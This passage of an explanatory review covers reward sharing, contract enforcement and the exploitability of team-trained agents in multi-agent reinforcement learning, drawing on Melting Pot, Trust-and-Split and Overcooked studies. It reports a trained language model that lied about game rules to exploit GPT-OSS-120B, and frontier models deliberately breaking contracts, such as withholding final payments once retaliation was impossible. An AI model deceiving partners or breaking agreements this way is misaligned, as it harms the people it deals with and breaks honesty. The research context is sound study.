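Willis and colleagues don't settle on a way to enforce reward-sharing agreements, but they list several options. Companies can sign legal contracts and sue if a partner does not pay. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, can make payments automatically when certain conditions hold. Reputation may be enough where people expect to deal with each other again. Each option depends on something outside the game, such as a court, a trusted computer system or a community that remembers who cheated.

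Enforcement also requires information. Fining an agent depends on knowing what it did, which is easy in Coins but harder in Clean Up, where defecting means failing to help. Sharing reward requires knowing what each agent earned rather than judging its actions, but an agent's owner can hide some of its earnings.

Suppose two owners in the 5-3-1-0 game agree to keep half of their payoffs, but each can hide a fifth of what they receive. Each then actually keeps 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is exactly the self-interest level. If they can hide any more, they again have an incentive to defect. Sharing more than the minimum leaves room for some cheating, which is an argument for full team reward even where less sharing would be enough in theory.

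An outside planner needs good information too. In Baumann and colleagues' main experiments, the planner could calculate exactly how its payments would affect the learners. When it had to estimate this from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average incentive rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have a reason to conceal how they work.

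Agreements can also stop working when payoffs change. If every payoff in the 5-3-1-0 game doubles, a lone defector gains 4 over mutual cooperation instead of 2, so a fine of 2.5 no longer deters it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found this problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where payoffs grew steadily during training. Two methods with incentives of limited size sustained cooperation when payoffs were stable but lost it when payoffs grew.

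Their alternative makes agents exchange the difference between their rewards, so a lone defector and its victim in effect swap payoffs. Cooperation continued because the payments grew with the rewards, but the method depends on each agent reporting its earnings honestly. Sharing a fixed fraction of rewards has the same advantage, since doubling every payoff leaves the self-interest level at 0.6.

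### Hold-outs and the cost of bargaining

In a group, each owner may prefer to stay out of an agreement that the others sign. In the ten-player game where each cooperator gives the others 3 in total and each defector gains 1, everyone gets 3 if all ten sign. If only nine sign, they can still make cooperation dominant among themselves, and each gets about 2.67. The tenth gets 3 from the nine cooperators and 1 from defecting, for a total of 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by signing.

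If the agreement takes effect only when all ten owners sign, refusing no longer brings this advantage, because one refusal leaves everyone with the mutual-defection payoff of 1. But owners may not believe that the others would abandon the deal after a refusal. The other nine would still gain by signing a smaller agreement, and an owner who expects them to do so has good reason to refuse.

Hold-outs have a different kind of power when a plan needs everyone's approval. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studies agents that can each veto a plan but can also promise payments if it goes ahead. In one example, five agents get 4, 1, 3, 2 and 3 from the default plan, and 2, 1, 2, 1 and 11 from an alternative. The alternative raises the total from 13 to 17, but three agents would get less. If the fifth agent pays them 2, 1 and 1, nobody is worse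 off than under the default, and the fifth agent still gets 7.

Kavner proves that a stable agreement, in which no group of agents can do better by jointly changing its votes and payments, always exists under this veto rule. Every such agreement chooses a plan with the highest total. The proof assumes that agents keep their promises and that payments are worth the same to everyone. Agents must still bargain over the gains. In the example, the fifth agent keeps the whole increase of 4, but the agents it compensates may want some of it.

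Even two players can find it hard to agree on a fair split. In another of Willis and colleagues' examples, Row gets 9 and Column gets 3 if both cooperate, and they get 3 and 1 if both defect. Under a simple sharing agreement that makes cooperation dominant, each gets 6. Row may object that it contributed most of the reward but gained only 3 over mutual defection, while Column gained 5. Letting Row keep more of its own payoff would bring back its incentive to defect. Willis and colleagues suggest giving part of Row's payoff to a neutral "lawyer", who returns it only to players that cooperated. The final payoffs could then be 8 and 4, but the players would still have to agree on that split.

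Some owners may rationally refuse to bargain. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 under a sharing agreement.

Contracts about actions can also take a lot of work to write, because they may need a payment for every combination of moves in every situation. Reward sharing needs only one decision before play begins, but the owners still have to find each other, agree on terms and set up enforcement. Two cars that meet once at a junction have no time to do this, so their manufacturers or a regulator would have to settle the terms beforehand.

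## How team-trained agents fare against selfish ones

When two agents meet without a contract or a planner, each owner depends on the policy its agent has learned. A team-trained agent's policy does little to protect its owner from a selfish partner, because of both the reward and the partners the agent trained with.

### Why team-trained agents learn no defence

Team reward counts a point the same whoever gets it. If a partner takes a point the agent would otherwise have had, the agent's owner is one point worse off, but the team's total stays the same. The learning algorithm changes the policy only in directions that raise the team reward, so it doesn't train the agent to guard against such a loss.

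In Coins, a theft also lowers the total, because the thief gains 1 and the victim loses 2. A team-trained agent has some reason to protect its own coins, for example by reaching them first. It has no immediate reason to take the thief's coins in return, since that would lower the total again. Retaliation would raise the total only if it made the thief stop stealing, and an agent can learn that it works only from a partner that steals and then stops when punished.

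Self-play does not provide such a partner. Early in training, both agents move almost at random and take coins of either colour. Once they learn to leave each other's coins alone, each trains almost entirely with a cooperator. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich also gave their basic agents only the current board as input, so an agent could not have used its partner's earlier moves to recognise it as a thief.

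A designer could add defectors to the training games, but this would only give team-trained agents the experience they lack. If a thief gained exactly what its victim lost, the shared reward would stay the same, so a team-trained agent could play thousands of games against thieves and still have no reason to stop them.

### Matches in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments date from 2017 and use small networks, but they measure exploitability more directly than many later studies. The researchers repeated the training 100 times in Coins and 18 times in their version of Pong, with about 40,000 games per run. They then had each pairing of agents play 1,000 fixed-length games. The table shows the average original payoffs.

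| Agent | Partner | Agent's score in Coins | Agent's score in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-trained | Team-trained | 68 | −1 |
| Team-trained | Own-reward | −56 | −26 |
| Own-reward | Team-trained | 109 | 13 |
| Own-reward | Own-reward | 2 | −7 |

Both games have the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich derive their three measures of success from such scores. Safety, for example, is an agent's score against an own-reward agent minus the score another own-reward agent would have got in its place. For the team-trained agent in Coins, safety is −56 − 2 = −58. A partner's incentive to cooperate with that agent is 68 − 109 = −41.

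The Coins scores can also be used to estimate how many coins the own-reward agent stole. If both colours appear equally often and the team-trained agent never takes its partner's coins, the scores imply that about 68 coins of each colour appear per game. They also imply that the own-reward agent collects all of its own coins and about 41 of its partner's, leaving the team-trained agent with 27. The team-trained agent therefore gains 27 points and loses about 82.

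In Pong, a player gains 1 for scoring and loses 2 when the opponent scores, so the scores of 13 and −26 mean that the own-reward agent scored about 13 times and the team-trained agent almost never. Even someone who owns both agents would gain little by team-training one of them, because the pair's total would rise only from −14 to −13, compared with a rise from 4 to 53 in Coins.

The own-reward agents in these matches had trained only against each other, so they had not learned to exploit cooperators specifically. In another Coins experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent for its own points. The new agent learned to exploit a fixed team-trained agent. It also learned to take every coin against a fixed own-reward agent, but much more slowly, because the experienced agent usually reached the coins first. It learned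 to cooperate only with a partner that played a form of tit-for-tat.

A generous partner therefore makes theft easier for a selfish learner to discover, because a beginner that wanders onto the wrong coin gets a point and suffers no consequences. It does not teach the learner to be generous. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this experiment in Pong, where training was unstable.

### Scoring less than a partner without losing out

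An agent can score lower than its partner and still score higher than a selfish agent would have in its place. The owner should care about the comparison with the selfish agent, which Lerer and Peysakhovich's safety measure captures.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both comparisons. Its cooperative agent cannot see its partner's rewards, so it estimates them from what it would earn itself in the partner's position. It then maximises its own expected reward plus a weighted version of that estimate, which roughly approximates team reward. The researchers paired this agent with a selfish learner in three repeated games. One was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number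 gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2.

| Game | Cooperative agent | Selfish learner facing it | Each of two selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7 |

The cooperative agent scores less than its partner in all three games, and Morri and colleagues describe it as easily exploited. It still earns 0.9 more in the Stag Hunt than a selfish agent earns with another selfish agent, but 2.1 less in the Traveler's Dilemma and 0.3 less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma difference is smaller than the variation in the agent's scores.

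Morri and colleagues also tested a two-player version of Clean Up. Replacing one of two selfish learners with the cooperative agent raised the total from 14 to 18. The remaining selfish learner picked about 100 apples instead of 40, though both figures varied widely between runs. Most of the gain may therefore have gone to the selfish learner's owner.

Results from negotiation are similarly mixed. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause had a positive or negative value for each agent, and neither could see the other's values. The agents exchanged up to 30 offers and made a deal when one repeated the offer it had just received.

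Selfish agents trained on the points they earned. The prosocial agents also trained on their own points, but only if the deal left both sides with a positive score and neither could do better without the other doing worse. Any other deal gave them a penalty. Among the deals that met both conditions, a prosocial agent still preferred the one that gave it the most points, so this is not team reward.

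Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every pairing. When the two had trained together, for example, the selfish agent averaged 0.73 of the maximum score and the prosocial agent 0.55. But two selfish agents from different training runs reached a deal 59% of the time, compared with 98% for two prosocial agents from different runs. The next table shows how the selfish and prosocial agents that had trained together each did when negotiating with agents from other runs.

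| Agent | Score against a prosocial stranger | Score against a selfish stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Selfish | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The selfish agent does slightly better than the prosocial one when paired with a prosocial stranger, but worse when paired with a selfish stranger, because conceding earns more than failing to agree. This makes the negotiation more like Chicken than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a share q of strangers is selfish, the prosocial agent earns more on average when 0.08q exceeds 0.03(1 − q), or when q is above about 27%. The differences are small and come from only a few trained agents, so the exact threshold is unreliable. Still, conceding can benefit an agent's owner even when the other side gains more.

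Sunder and colleagues also had 38 people negotiate with the agents. The selfish agents outscored people in 61% and 68% of games, while the prosocial agents did so in 37% and 40%. But the selfish agents' average scores were 0.58 and 0.61, hardly higher than the prosocial agents' 0.58 and 0.57. They won more often mainly because the people facing them scored less. The researchers had offered participants a reward for outscoring the agent, which may have made them less willing to accept an unequal deal.

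### Language models in Trust-and-Split

Large language models can talk to their partners, so a selfish model can also mislead a trusting one. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues studied this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), using a game called Trust-and-Split in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other.

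Neither player knows who has the winning hand until they talk. Each sends one message, then both request a number of coins at the same time. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. Both players then see the hands and requests, so each can tell whether its partner lied and respond in later rounds.

The total is highest when both players describe their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so each earns an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5.

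Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by self-play. They repeated the training eight times with each type of reward and then paired the resulting agents.

| Agent | With a team-trained partner | With an own-reward partner |
|---|---|---|
| Team-trained | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Own-reward | 50.6 | 27.5 |

When paired with a cooperator, the own-reward agent earns 50.6, barely more than the 49.9 a team-trained agent would earn in its place. The cooperator earns 32.4 less than it does with its own type. Most of that value is lost to both players, because coins go to the player for whom they are worth less.

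The low score of 17.5 also helps separate the two causes of exploitability. Suppose an honest cooperator asks for nothing when it has the losing hand and for all ten coins when it has the winning one. Against a partner that always asks for everything, it gets 0 with the losing hand and 50 with the winning one, an average of 25. This is only 2.5 less than another defector would get. The team-trained agents scored 7.5 less than this honest cooperator, so they must often have failed to claim all ten coins when they had the winning hand. Team reward would have favoured claiming them, since the coins were worth more to the cooperator. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with selfish partners, and training with such partners could reduce it.

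Unconditional generosity can lower an agent's score even without talk or training. Piche and colleagues wrote strategies by hand for a simpler game in which both players can see what the items are worth to each other. When a cooperator played a defector, the cooperator scored 68.3 and the defector 141.7, while two defectors scored 82.5 each.

### A learner that exploited GPT-OSS-120B

Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish 7-billion-parameter model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model from OpenAI. They trained the smaller model on its own score and kept the larger one fixed, at low reasoning effort. The smaller model did poorly at first, but began to exploit the larger one after about 50 training steps, and the gap between them kept widening. The result is an average over three runs.

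In the transcripts, the learner sometimes misstated the rules. When it had scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, then ask GPT-OSS-120B to request fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted, and in one transcript it spent its reasoning on arithmetic without considering whether its partner was lying. The same method worked against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

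Neither OpenAI model had trained on the players' summed scores in this game, so an agent can be exploited even without team reward. A model that cooperates because of its general training can have the same weakness if it trusts its partner and does not adapt when the partner abuses that trust. But the experiment does not show that generosity was the cause, because a selfish model that believed the false rule might also have asked for too little. The smaller model also had many training games to search for a weakness, while GPT-OSS-120B could not learn from one game to the next.

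A selfish negotiator may not need to train against a partner to gain an advantage over it. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on its own economic results. The model earned more than twice the reward of much larger general-purpose models, and it kept its advantage against stronger partners it had not met in training.

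Newer models do defend themselves when the betrayal is obvious. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash acted as customer or supplier under 180 catering contracts, sometimes with exploiters that never paid or delivered anything. When the partner broke the contract first, the models broke it in return in 89.5% to 100% of games. Some were slow to do so. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped delivering, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. This is an easier test than Trust-and-Split, because a customer that never pays is easier to recognise than a partner that lies about the rules.

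### How common defectors would have to be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an owner does better with a defector than with a cooperator, however rare other defectors are. This weakens the defence of team reward that exploitation matters only if defectors are common. If a share q of partners defects and the rest cooperate, an agent that always defects earns 2 − q more per round than one that always cooperates. This advantage is positive for every q and largest when no partners defect. The scores from Trust-and-Split also favour the own-reward agent at every share of defectors, since it earns more with either kind of partner.

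The reply is more persuasive if the alternative is an agent that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. This agent would earn 1 instead of 0 with each defector, so on average it would earn only q more per round than an unconditional cooperator, where q is the share of partners who defect. If 5% of partners defect, it would average 2.90 per round instead of 2.85.

A defence can also mistake cooperative partners for defectors. Suppose it does this with a share e of them, and cooperation with those partners breaks down for the rest of a long game. Each mistake lowers the agent's payoff by 2 per round, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If 5% of partners are defectors, the defence loses more than it gains when 0.95 × 2e exceeds 0.05, or when e is above about 2.6%. An owner whose agent rarely meets defectors may therefore reasonably prefer a simple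 cooperator to an agent with an unreliable defence.

This argument depends on the share of defectors staying low, but agents that always cooperate give selfish learners a reason to defect. The new agent in Coins and the model that exploited GPT-OSS-120B both learned to be selfish by playing with a partner that let them profit from it.

Training agents on their own reward also produces defectors when conditional cooperation is possible. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained simple agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents could remember the previous round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated reliably only when the researchers lowered the payoff for defecting against a cooperator so far that the game was no longer a dilemma. Piche and colleagues found the same tendency in language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the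 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all began fairly cooperative and became selfish as they trained on their own scores.

Even without such training, current models often break agreements when told to earn as much as possible. Sajja and colleagues paired their three models with partners that kept to the contract for as long as the model did. As suppliers, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games as a customer, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate.

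Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, greatly reduced these rates. But the models earned less when Sajja and colleagues combined a ban on defection with incentives such as repeated dealings. As suppliers, they earned much less than a program that kept to the contract as long as its partner did. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out.

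## How team-trained agents fare with unfamiliar partners

Agents can fail to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose two designers each train a pair of delivery robots on team reward, and the robots often have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. One pair learns to keep left and the other to keep right. Both pairs do well in training, but a robot from one pair will block a robot from the other, although neither gains by it.

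A defector gains by exploiting its partner, but both robots lose when their habits clash. Retaliation may help against a defector, but it would make things worse in the corridor. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of what Piche and colleagues' team-trained models lost to selfish partners, but those partners also exploited them. To separate the two effects, researchers need to use cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together, and choose partners whose aims they know.

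### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite from which Willis and colleagues later took their three games. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with both.

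Melting Pot calls a game's map, objects and rules its substrate. The 2021 version has 21 substrates, with two to sixteen players each. There are more than 80 test scenarios, each combining a substrate with a background population, which is a set of bots that the tested agents never meet in training. Agents can train on a substrate without restriction, but they cannot learn during a test.

The researchers knew roughly how each bot would behave because they trained it on a special reward, such as one for playing rock in a version of rock, paper, scissors. For more complex behaviour, they wrote short programs that switch between trained skills. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it.

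In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which have to fit in with the bots' habits. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few outsiders. Some scenarios split the places equally between the two. A universalization test fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The main score is the average original payoff of the tested agents alone.

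Leibo and colleagues compared two general learning algorithms, the well-established A3C and the newer V-MPO, with OPRE, which is designed for games with several agents. With each algorithm, they trained one group of agents per substrate on their individual rewards and another on team reward. They skipped the team-reward group in zero-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to zero. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

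### Lower scores with cooperative strangers

The team-trained agents scored lower overall than agents trained on their own reward. The gap was clearest in eight-player versions of simple games. Players walk around collecting tokens that stand for moves, and when one player fires a beam at another, both get a payoff that depends on the tokens they have collected. In the Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 2 whatever the other does, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0. In Bach or Stravinsky, players earn points only if their choices match. One gets 3 for matching on Bach and 2 for matching on Stravinsky, and the other gets the reverse. In Pure Coordination, there are three colours, and both players get 1 if they choose the same one.

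The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the three algorithms.

| Game | Co-players | Own-reward agents | Team-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Training group | 26.8 to 29.8 | 25.4 to 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag hunters | 29.8 to 34.2 | 16.4 to 20.9 |
| Stag Hunt | Hare hunters | 20.8 to 28.6 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Training group | 7.8 to 10.8 | 8.1 to 10.6 |
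| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach players | 1.9 to 8.9 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Stravinsky players | 1.3 to 2.3 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Pure Coordination | Training group | 4.1 to 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| Pure Coordination | Players of one colour | 0.9 to 2.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

In the Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the team-trained agents did about as well as, or better than, the own-reward agents during training. When they met unfamiliar partners, their scores fell much closer to that of an agent that moves at random. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to team-trained agents learning only to cooperate, which lets defectors exploit them.

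That explanation does not fit these partners. Stag hunters and Bach players do better when a visitor coordinates with them, and a hare hunter gets 2 points from an encounter whether the visitor hunts stag or hare. A visitor that hunts stag among hare hunters earns little because it does not adapt to them.

Own-reward agents had trouble with strangers too. None of them did well with Stravinsky players, and in Pure Coordination their scores fell by at least a third. But when seven agents from the same group played Pure Coordination with a single stranger, both kinds of agent scored nearly as well as in training. The researchers trained only one group per algorithm and game, so some differences may come from the habits each group happened to form.

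In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, team-trained agents averaged 18.6 to 22.8 with one another, but a single team-trained agent earned only 5.5 to 6.0 when it joined seven bots that almost always cooperate. Clashing habits may explain only part of this gap. After each encounter, the game removes the player with the lower payoff for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the player that fired the beam stays, so when two cooperators meet, each can benefit itself by firing first. Team-trained agents had little reason to learn to do this, because under team reward it hardly matters which of them stays. Failing to fire first could also have lowered their scores among the stag hunters, and the published scores do not separate this effect from that of clashing habits.

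The bots earned more on average when they played with team-trained agents. The main exceptions were games where the team-trained agents had not learned the task, partly because shared reward can cause idling. In Chicken, the bots earned far more, but their earnings were slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a generous agent to exploit. Someone who cares about everyone's payoffs might therefore prefer team-trained agents in games where the agents' owners would not.

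### Fixed division of labour

Team reward succeeded most clearly in Clean Up, where only the team-trained agents learned to do significantly better than random play. In training, they averaged 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6 points per agent under the three algorithms, while all three own-reward groups scored zero. In the universalization test, seven copies of one member of the 188.6-point group averaged only 13.5.

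A fixed division of labour would explain this. If one of the seven agents always cleans and the other six always pick apples, they do well together. But seven copies of the cleaner would pick nothing, and with seven copies of a picker, no apples would grow because none of them would clean.

Melting Pot penalises such specialisation even without the universalization test, because it fills each place by drawing an agent independently from the trained group. If one agent in seven is a cleaner, seven draws will include no cleaner with probability (6/7)⁷, or about 34%. Four draws will include none about 54% of the time.

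This matters for a scenario in which four tested agents share Clean Up with three bots that pick apples and never clean. The best team-trained group averaged 28.4 there. The bots exploited the group by eating apples that others had made possible by cleaning. But some of the drop from 188.6 may have come from groups of four that happened to contain too few cleaners, which would have earned little with any partners who did not clean.

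Own-reward training can produce the same brittleness. In a game about chemical reactions, a group of OPRE agents trained on their own rewards averaged 237.9 in training and 1.5 in the universalization test. Leibo and colleagues accept that fixed roles can be efficient, but they want agents that can take on whichever role is needed. That flexibility matters less to someone who always deploys the same seven robots together, unless one of them breaks down.

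### Balancing selfishness and concern for others

Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances, since neither selfish nor prosocial training did best everywhere. Their results from a sixteen-player version of Commons Harvest show why always favoring one can fail even within a single game. The unfamiliar partners in these tests pick apples unsustainably and use a beam to remove other players.

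| Players in Commons Harvest | Own-reward agents | Team-trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 from the training group | 16.1 to 16.3 | 51.2 to 65.7 |
| 14 from the training group and 2 outsiders | 16.1 to 16.2 | 16.4 to 24.5 |
| 10 from the training group and 6 outsiders | 15.9 to 16.7 | 5.5 to 13.4 |

Without outsiders, team reward triples or quadruples the agents' payoffs. Two outsiders remove most of the advantage, and six reverse it. An agent that could tell which situation it was in would pick apples more slowly among its teammates and faster when outsiders were about to take them anyway.

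The lower overall score of team-trained agents is weaker evidence, because it depends on which scenarios the designers included. In one test, a lone visitor plays Chicken with seven bots that always give way, and the designers describe exploiting them as the correct policy. Visitors trained on their own reward earned 70.2 to 76.7, while team-trained visitors earned 21.2 to 33.7. An agent can therefore raise its average by exploiting generous partners as well as by coordinating with them. An owner who cares only about its own agent may want it to do both, but a city that licenses self-driving cars would not want the exploitation.

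### Later versions and newer results

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They also added games in which players have different roles, trained three groups per algorithm and substrate instead of one, and adjusted the algorithms' settings. Team-trained agents still did worse overall, but they now did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. They were again the only agents to beat random play in Clean Up.

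The poor Stag Hunt results therefore did not last and should not count as a general finding about team reward. A3C also moved from last to first among the algorithms after the researchers renamed it and added a component that keeps rewards on a steady scale. Because both the agents and the tests changed between versions, it is unclear what improved the team-trained agents' results.

Agapiou and colleagues also warn that their scores for Coins are misleading. They score each agent on a scale from the worst result to the best, and random play does so badly in Coins that every trained agent looks good by comparison. None of the trained agents learned to cooperate there, even with team reward, although team reward worked in Coins for Lerer and Peysakhovich.

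*Beyond the high score* (2025) reports that researchers still use the suite and that a contest based on it drew 26 entries, which the organisers scored in 51 scenarios.

More recent training results also favour sharing rewards, though often only in part. Guo and colleagues varied how much each agent valued a co-player's point relative to its own. In Clean Up, the average return was 0 when agents ignored each other's points, 1,780 when they gave them half weight and 970 under full team reward. In seven of nine games, agents came within 5% of the best result with less than full sharing. The agents earned these scores with their training partners, so the scores do not show how they would do with strangers.

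Guo and colleagues also mixed team-trained agents with own-reward ones. In an open version of Commons Harvest, a single own-reward agent did severe harm because it tended to take the last apple in a patch, after which none grew back. The team-trained agents had learned to leave apples for later, which had served the group well but made them easier to exploit. They picked even less when a defector was present.

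### The same weakness without any conflict

Some Melting Pot games have no conflict of interest, such as Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare meals together in a small kitchen. In one Melting Pot 2.0 test, an agent that moved at random scored higher than every trained agent, because it stayed out of the competent bots' way while the trained agents interfered with them.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied how agents work with people in a two-player cooking game resembling Overcooked. Both cooks receive the same reward, so training an agent on its own reward is the same as training it on the team's. They found that agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with human partners they did worse than agents trained with a model of human play. People had no reason to exploit the self-play agents, which did worse because they had not learned to work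 with anyone who cooked differently.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play causes this problem in cooperative games. In a zero-sum game, an agent gains by finding a weakness in its opponent, which then has to change, so each keeps giving the other something new to learn. In a cooperative game, once two agents find a plan that works, neither has a reason to try another, so they rarely experience different ways of playing.

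Working with a new partner without any practice together is called zero-shot coordination. Team-trained agents' difficulty with it comes partly from self-play rather than from summing rewards. But team reward turns a social dilemma into a game with a common goal, and so exposes agents to the same problem. Own-reward agents may sometimes cope better with strangers because conflicts in training exposed them to a wider range of behaviour.

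Jha and colleagues use a small grid game to show how agents trained as a team can fail with unfamiliar partners. Two agents start on opposite sides and must reach different green squares, one above them and one below. In one training run, the red agent may learn to go up and the blue agent down, while in another run they may learn the reverse. If the red agent from the first run is paired with the blue agent from the second, both go up and they fail.

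### Avoiding arbitrary habits

One remedy is to discourage agents from relying on choices that a stranger could not guess. Hu and colleagues (2020) call their version Other-Play. Two of them, Lerer and Peysakhovich, had set this coordination problem aside in their earlier research on social dilemmas.

The researchers illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking beforehand. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play, a pair will usually settle on one of the nine. If two agents from different pairs have each settled on one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. They would do much better if both chose the tenth lever, the only one a stranger can single out.

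Other-Play does this by randomly relabelling interchangeable options during training. If an agent learns to pull lever 3, its partner's lever 3 is often a different lever, but the 0.9 lever is the same for both. Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so a private code that depends on a particular colour will fail with a stranger. Agents trained with Other-Play scored higher with independently trained partners than agents trained by ordinary self-play did.

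The method requires the designer to know which options are interchangeable. It also doesn't account for other differences in partners' habits, such as a human cook's preference for carrying plates before onions.

### Varied partners and varied environments

Designers can instead train an agent with many partners. Fictitious Co-Play first trains several pairs by self-play and saves copies of the agents at different stages of learning. It then trains a new agent to work with all of them, so it has to cooperate with clumsy partners as well as skilled ones with different habits. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports strong results in Overcooked with unfamiliar agents and with people, without training on human data. In the grid game, such an agent can learn to go up if its partner goes down, and vice versa.

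Training with many partners does not necessarily help an agent in a new environment. Jha and colleagues tested agents in 100 Overcooked kitchens they had never seen. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in all of them. So did agents trained with E3T, a method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains the agent to predict them. Both kinds of agent had learned sequences of movements for one kitchen.

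Jha and colleagues therefore varied the kitchens and kept a single partner. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, trains an agent with a copy of itself in a different, randomly generated kitchen each time. They gave every method the same three billion training steps. In five standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents did better with unfamiliar partners than any of the rival agents, although only the rivals had trained in those kitchens. Training the cross-environment agents further in a single kitchen improved their scores there but made them worse in new kitchens.

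The researchers then had 80 people play with the agents in two of the harder kitchens. The new agents scored higher than those from Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary self-play, but lower than those from E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens. Participants still rated the new agents the most adaptable and least frustrating. The new agents also bumped into people least often, and Jha and colleagues suspect they had learned a general habit of getting out of the way. Adapting to a person can lower the score if that person has a poor plan.

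Training in new kitchens could prepare an agent for new partners because a rule such as "the red agent goes up" stops working when the squares move, so agents have to respond to where their partner is heading. A simpler explanation is that random kitchens supply many more situations, which may help even if the agents learn nothing general about cooperation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because those partners lead them into situations they never saw in training. Gessler and colleagues consider the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. In their new version, having seen every situation is not enough to coordinate well.

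Designers can also vary partners in games with some conflict. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train one agent with a pool of different policies and adjust its network to the behaviour of the agents around it (*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*). They report better results than earlier methods in Overcooked and Melting Pot.

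### Why variety does not teach resistance to defectors

In Overcooked, partners may be slow or follow an unfamiliar plan, but they never gain when the agent loses, so the agent does best by adapting to them. Training with such partners makes an agent more accommodating, which is helpful when a partner is clumsy but harmful when a partner tries to exploit it. Varying the environment doesn't expose the agent to exploitative partners either, because it still trains with a copy of itself. An agent that has learned to get out of people's way may do the same for a selfish driver who never gives way.

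If the agent still trains on team reward, adding defectors to its training partners helps only in some games. It can teach the agent to protect itself in games where defecting against a defector raises the total payoff, such as one with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1. In the 5-3-1-0 game, cooperating gives the higher total even against a defector, so the agent learns to keep cooperating even when it recognizes one. There, the designer has to change the agent's reward as well as its training partners.

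## Building tit-for-tat from learned policies

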